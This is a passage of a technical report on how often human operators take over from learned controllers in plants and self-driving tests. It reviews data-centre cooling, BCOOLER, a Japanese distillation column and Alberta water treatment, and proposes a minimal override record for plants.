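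Operators can also meet a target in more dangerous ways, such as delaying a takeover until it is too late to work. Training is a better way to increase use. Forbes and colleagues report that at Saudi Aramco, which has more than 100 MPC controllers, use was clearly better at sites where operators had basic MPC training and communicated well with engineers. They give no figures, and well-run sites may be better at training and communication as well as at using MPC.

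California's disengagement reports are a well-known public count of takeovers. Testing rules dating from 2014 required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads with a safety driver to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed, or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. The department proposed revised rules in April 2025 that would change what companies report, so figures from different years may not be comparable.

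The 2014 definition leaves out routine takeovers, such as a driver ending a test, for the same reason that a plant should separate probe cleaning from other overrides. But the company that decides whether safety required a takeover also benefits from a low count. The equivalent at a plant would be letting the team that built the controller decide which overrides were justified.

Miles per disengagement has the same weakness as time in automatic, because it depends on where the cars drive. Suppose a car needs one disengagement every 2,000 miles in a city and one every 20,000 on motorways. A company that tests it only in the city would report 5 disengagements per 10,000 miles. If the company did 90% of its testing on motorways and the rest in the city, it would report just under 1, with the same car and drivers. A company that wanted to improve its cars would have good reason to test in the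 city, where they would meet more situations they couldn't handle, but its disengagement rate would then look about five times worse.

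## What plants running learned controllers report about overrides

Companies that run learned controllers in plants publish much less about takeovers than self-driving car companies in California have had to. The best-documented cases are the cooling systems of Google's data centres and of two commercial sites, a distillation column in Japan, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia and a water treatment project in Alberta. Nearly all the figures come from organisations that built, sold, funded or bought the controllers, and no independent group seems to have published a check of them.

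### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built software that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and sends the best one to a local control system, which checks it against its own limits.

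Operators can leave AI control at any time. The site's ordinary rules then take over, so nobody has to run the cooling by hand. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They don't report how often operators left AI control, or for how long, so selection bias could have inflated the 30% figure.

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% from the earlier advisory version. Gamble and Gao say they limited the automatic version to a narrower operating range for safety and accepted smaller savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

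It isn't certain that this system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it, for lack of a public primary source that rules out predictive control. However, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. (This is a different team from the one behind RLIF.)

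The learned controller BCOOLER ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and pump flow, while a hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run. For three months at each site, BCOOLER alternated daily with a rule-based controller from Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

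Luo and colleagues give the fullest description of the handover. Rule-based control ran the building until its operator flipped a switch to allow control by BCOOLER, the AI controller. AI control ended automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or produced no action. Trane or the DeepMind and Google team could also disable AI control if they were uncomfortable with BCOOLER's recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restore it. Only the manual disabling is an override, and Luo and colleagues give no count of manual disablings or automatic fallbacks.

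Because BCOOLER and the rules were scheduled on alternating days, BCOOLER's time in automatic could hardly exceed 50%, however much anyone trusted it. The schedule made the energy comparison fairer, since nobody chose easy days for the AI. Luo and colleagues also compared the controllers only at similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. But if someone disabled BCOOLER for a reason that temperature and load don't capture, its results would omit the difficult hours that followed. Comparing all the days scheduled for BCOOLER with all the days scheduled for the rules would avoid this, but would include some hours when BCOOLER was off.

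### A distillation column and a gas plant

ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID nor more advanced control had worked for this task. The controller that took over these adjustments uses FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

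The algorithm learned on a simulator. One of the checks that followed, according to Yokogawa (2022), was whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, operators then spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. If the recommendations came as often as the operators' old adjustments, the operators would have made about 17,500 decisions to accept or reject one. Neither Yokogawa nor ENEOS seems to have published how many they rejected.

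From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller moved the valves itself for 840 hours. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 users conference that operators never took over manually in that time. This is the closest any of these companies has come to publishing an override count. If takeovers happen independently at a steady rate, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 0.36 per 100 hours, or about one every 12 days, compared with the invented tank's rate of 6.3 per 100 hours.

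But the operators did want to take over. In Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Four such calls would mean that an operator considered a takeover about once every nine days, yet the override count is still zero. The case study doesn't explain why they asked first. They may have done so because this was a demonstration and one takeover would have ended the unbroken run. In an emergency, calling first would delay a takeover.

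The Yokkaichi plant could stop the AI and return to normal control, with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. For these two valves, that had meant adjusting them by hand. Google's operators and Trane had working automatic rules to fall back on, so a takeover at Yokkaichi probably demands more of the operator. Sakura says the controller has been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems, but he doesn't say how many times operators took over. That is a long time for a learned controller, and some operators may have had little recent practice with the valves as a result.

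Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and eliminated manual inputs. Claims about reduced manual inputs are easy to misread as evidence about overrides. Adjusting the valves by hand every 15 minutes for 840 hours would have taken 3,360 rounds of adjustments. When a controller takes over that work, manual interventions fall sharply even if operators override it every day.

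The most recent large installation is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP controllers were running the plant's acid gas removal unit, which uses an amine solution to strip unwanted gases from natural gas. The project trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Initial results showed 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention". Yokogawa gives no number for that decrease, and this announcement, too, leaves unclear whether operators made fewer routine adjustments or took over from the AI less often. It also doesn't describe how operators take over. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

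### Water treatment in Alberta

The water project began on a miniature plant, which researchers and their partners planned to build inside the town of Drayton Valley's treatment plant, according to University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* (2020). Alberta Innovates, which helped pay for the pilot, says the learning algorithm adjusted pumping, cleaning cycles and the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes particles clump together. The hope was to use the same system later in the main plant. CIFAR's *Artificial intelligence AI provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water* (2021) adds that the controller was meant to cope with murky river water, failed pumps and fouled membranes, conditions in which a cautious operator might take over.

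Two of the researchers, Martha White and Adam White, founded RLCore, the start-up behind the product mentioned with the football match at the start of this report. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* says the project cut chemical use by 13% and water wasted in cleaning by 15%. *From Research to Reality*, from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), says the technology is active in three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia. Both founders are Amii fellows, so Amii is not an independent source. None of these figures shows how often operators overrode the controller.

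In the group's published research, Janjua and White compared a predictor that kept learning from a water treatment plant's data with one that stopped learning before it went into service. They concluded that continued learning is important, but they studied prediction, not control. If a controller kept learning, old overrides would also go out of date, as they would with monthly retraining at the tank.

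### Where the overrides went

None of these accounts describes a controller that learned from takeovers, whether by copying the operator or by counting the takeover as a penalty. RLCore told WaterWorld that its software doesn't learn directly from what operators do during a takeover. Only the cooling paper gives enough detail to infer what probably happened to the takeover data.

BCOOLER retrained every day, but only on data from when it was controlling the plant. The team discarded about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller because the rules kept many settings constant. A model trained on that data learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the plant's condition alone. BCOOLER's own data were more varied, partly because it chose 5% of its actions at random, favouring those with promising but uncertain predictions.

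This filter would also have removed the hours after a takeover, because the rules were in control then. Removing them loses little information about how the equipment responds, but it leaves the conditions that led someone to disable BCOOLER underrepresented in its training data, just as severe storms are underrepresented in the tank's automatic hours.

BCOOLER scored each decision by the average power use over the next 15 minutes. Unless the engineers removed them, the last two five-minute decisions before a takeover would have scores that included power used while the rules controlled the plant. The short horizon gave BCOOLER little opportunity to learn to avoid takeovers, although it wasn't chosen for that reason. The building's safety checks could also change an action before it reached the equipment, and the paper doesn't say whether the training data contained the requested action or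 the executed one.

Takeovers and fallbacks did change the design. BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's condition, and the facility managers had never needed to write their constraints down so precisely. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. Engineers traced these conflicts and worked with Trane to correct them. Other fallbacks led the engineers to faulty sensor data.

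They also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the rule-based controller's, which let them find unnecessary constraints without waiting for a fallback. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. Engineers at the tank could make the same comparison with operators' setpoints to find limits that the operators themselves don't follow.

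At Yokkaichi, too, feedback reached the controller through engineers. According to the case study, a new version of the controller started in April 2022, after Yokogawa studied how the first one behaved and ENEOS supplied data analyses. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. Both may be true, if the old model would have worked and Yokogawa improved it anyway. But anyone analysing that year's record would need to know which version was running each day.

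### The missing figures and the smallest record that would supply them

No one seems to have published a takeover rate for a learned controller in routine plant operation, or a time-in-automatic figure comparable to the uptime averages for MPC. No company appears to have published operators' reasons for taking over, the hours spent under clamped limits, or a review of how many takeovers were justified.

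The necessary record is small. This table shows it for one takeover at the invented tank.

| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:10, back to automatic at 06:20 | Counting the takeover once and measuring its length |
| Mode, requested and actual | Operator control, at the operator's request | Separating overrides from automatic fallbacks |
| Proposed action, with policy version | 1.0 mg/L, version 14 | Checking whether the override changed anything |
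| Executed action | 2.6 mg/L | Fitting plant models and training the controller |
| Target and limits | No ammonia target; 0.8 to 3.0 mg/L allowed | Finding clamps, including forgotten ones |
| Operator's reason | Field crew reports a discharge | Separating doubts about the controller from maintenance and outside information |
| What was known then | Inflow and ammonia readings, active alarms, the crew's call at 02:05 | Modelling the operator's choice and judging it without hindsight |

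The software should write a row at every control step, including during quiet hours, and whenever someone changes a mode, target or limit. One row every 15 minutes would come to 35,040 rows a year for the tank, plus the changes, which is very little data for a historian. The historian already stores electricity use and later ammonia readings, which can be matched to each row by timestamp.

Recording what was known at the time of an override needs the most care. If a laboratory sample is taken at 02:00 and the result comes back at 09:00, the data historian may store the result under 02:00. An analyst would then think the operator had seen it. Each value should therefore carry the time it became available, and later corrections should go in a separate column.

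The reason is the only field that takes the operator any effort. The switch must work before anyone types anything, so the software should prompt for the reason afterwards, ideally before the end of the shift, and record when the operator answered. A short list of reasons with room for a comment would be enough, as long as it includes "I didn't understand the move". Operators won't choose that option if managers use it against them.

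Even this record would have missed the phone calls at Yokkaichi. A plant could add a "considered taking over" button that leaves the controller on and stores the same fields. Operators wouldn't always press it, so the count would be a minimum, but it would identify some of the hours when they had doubts.
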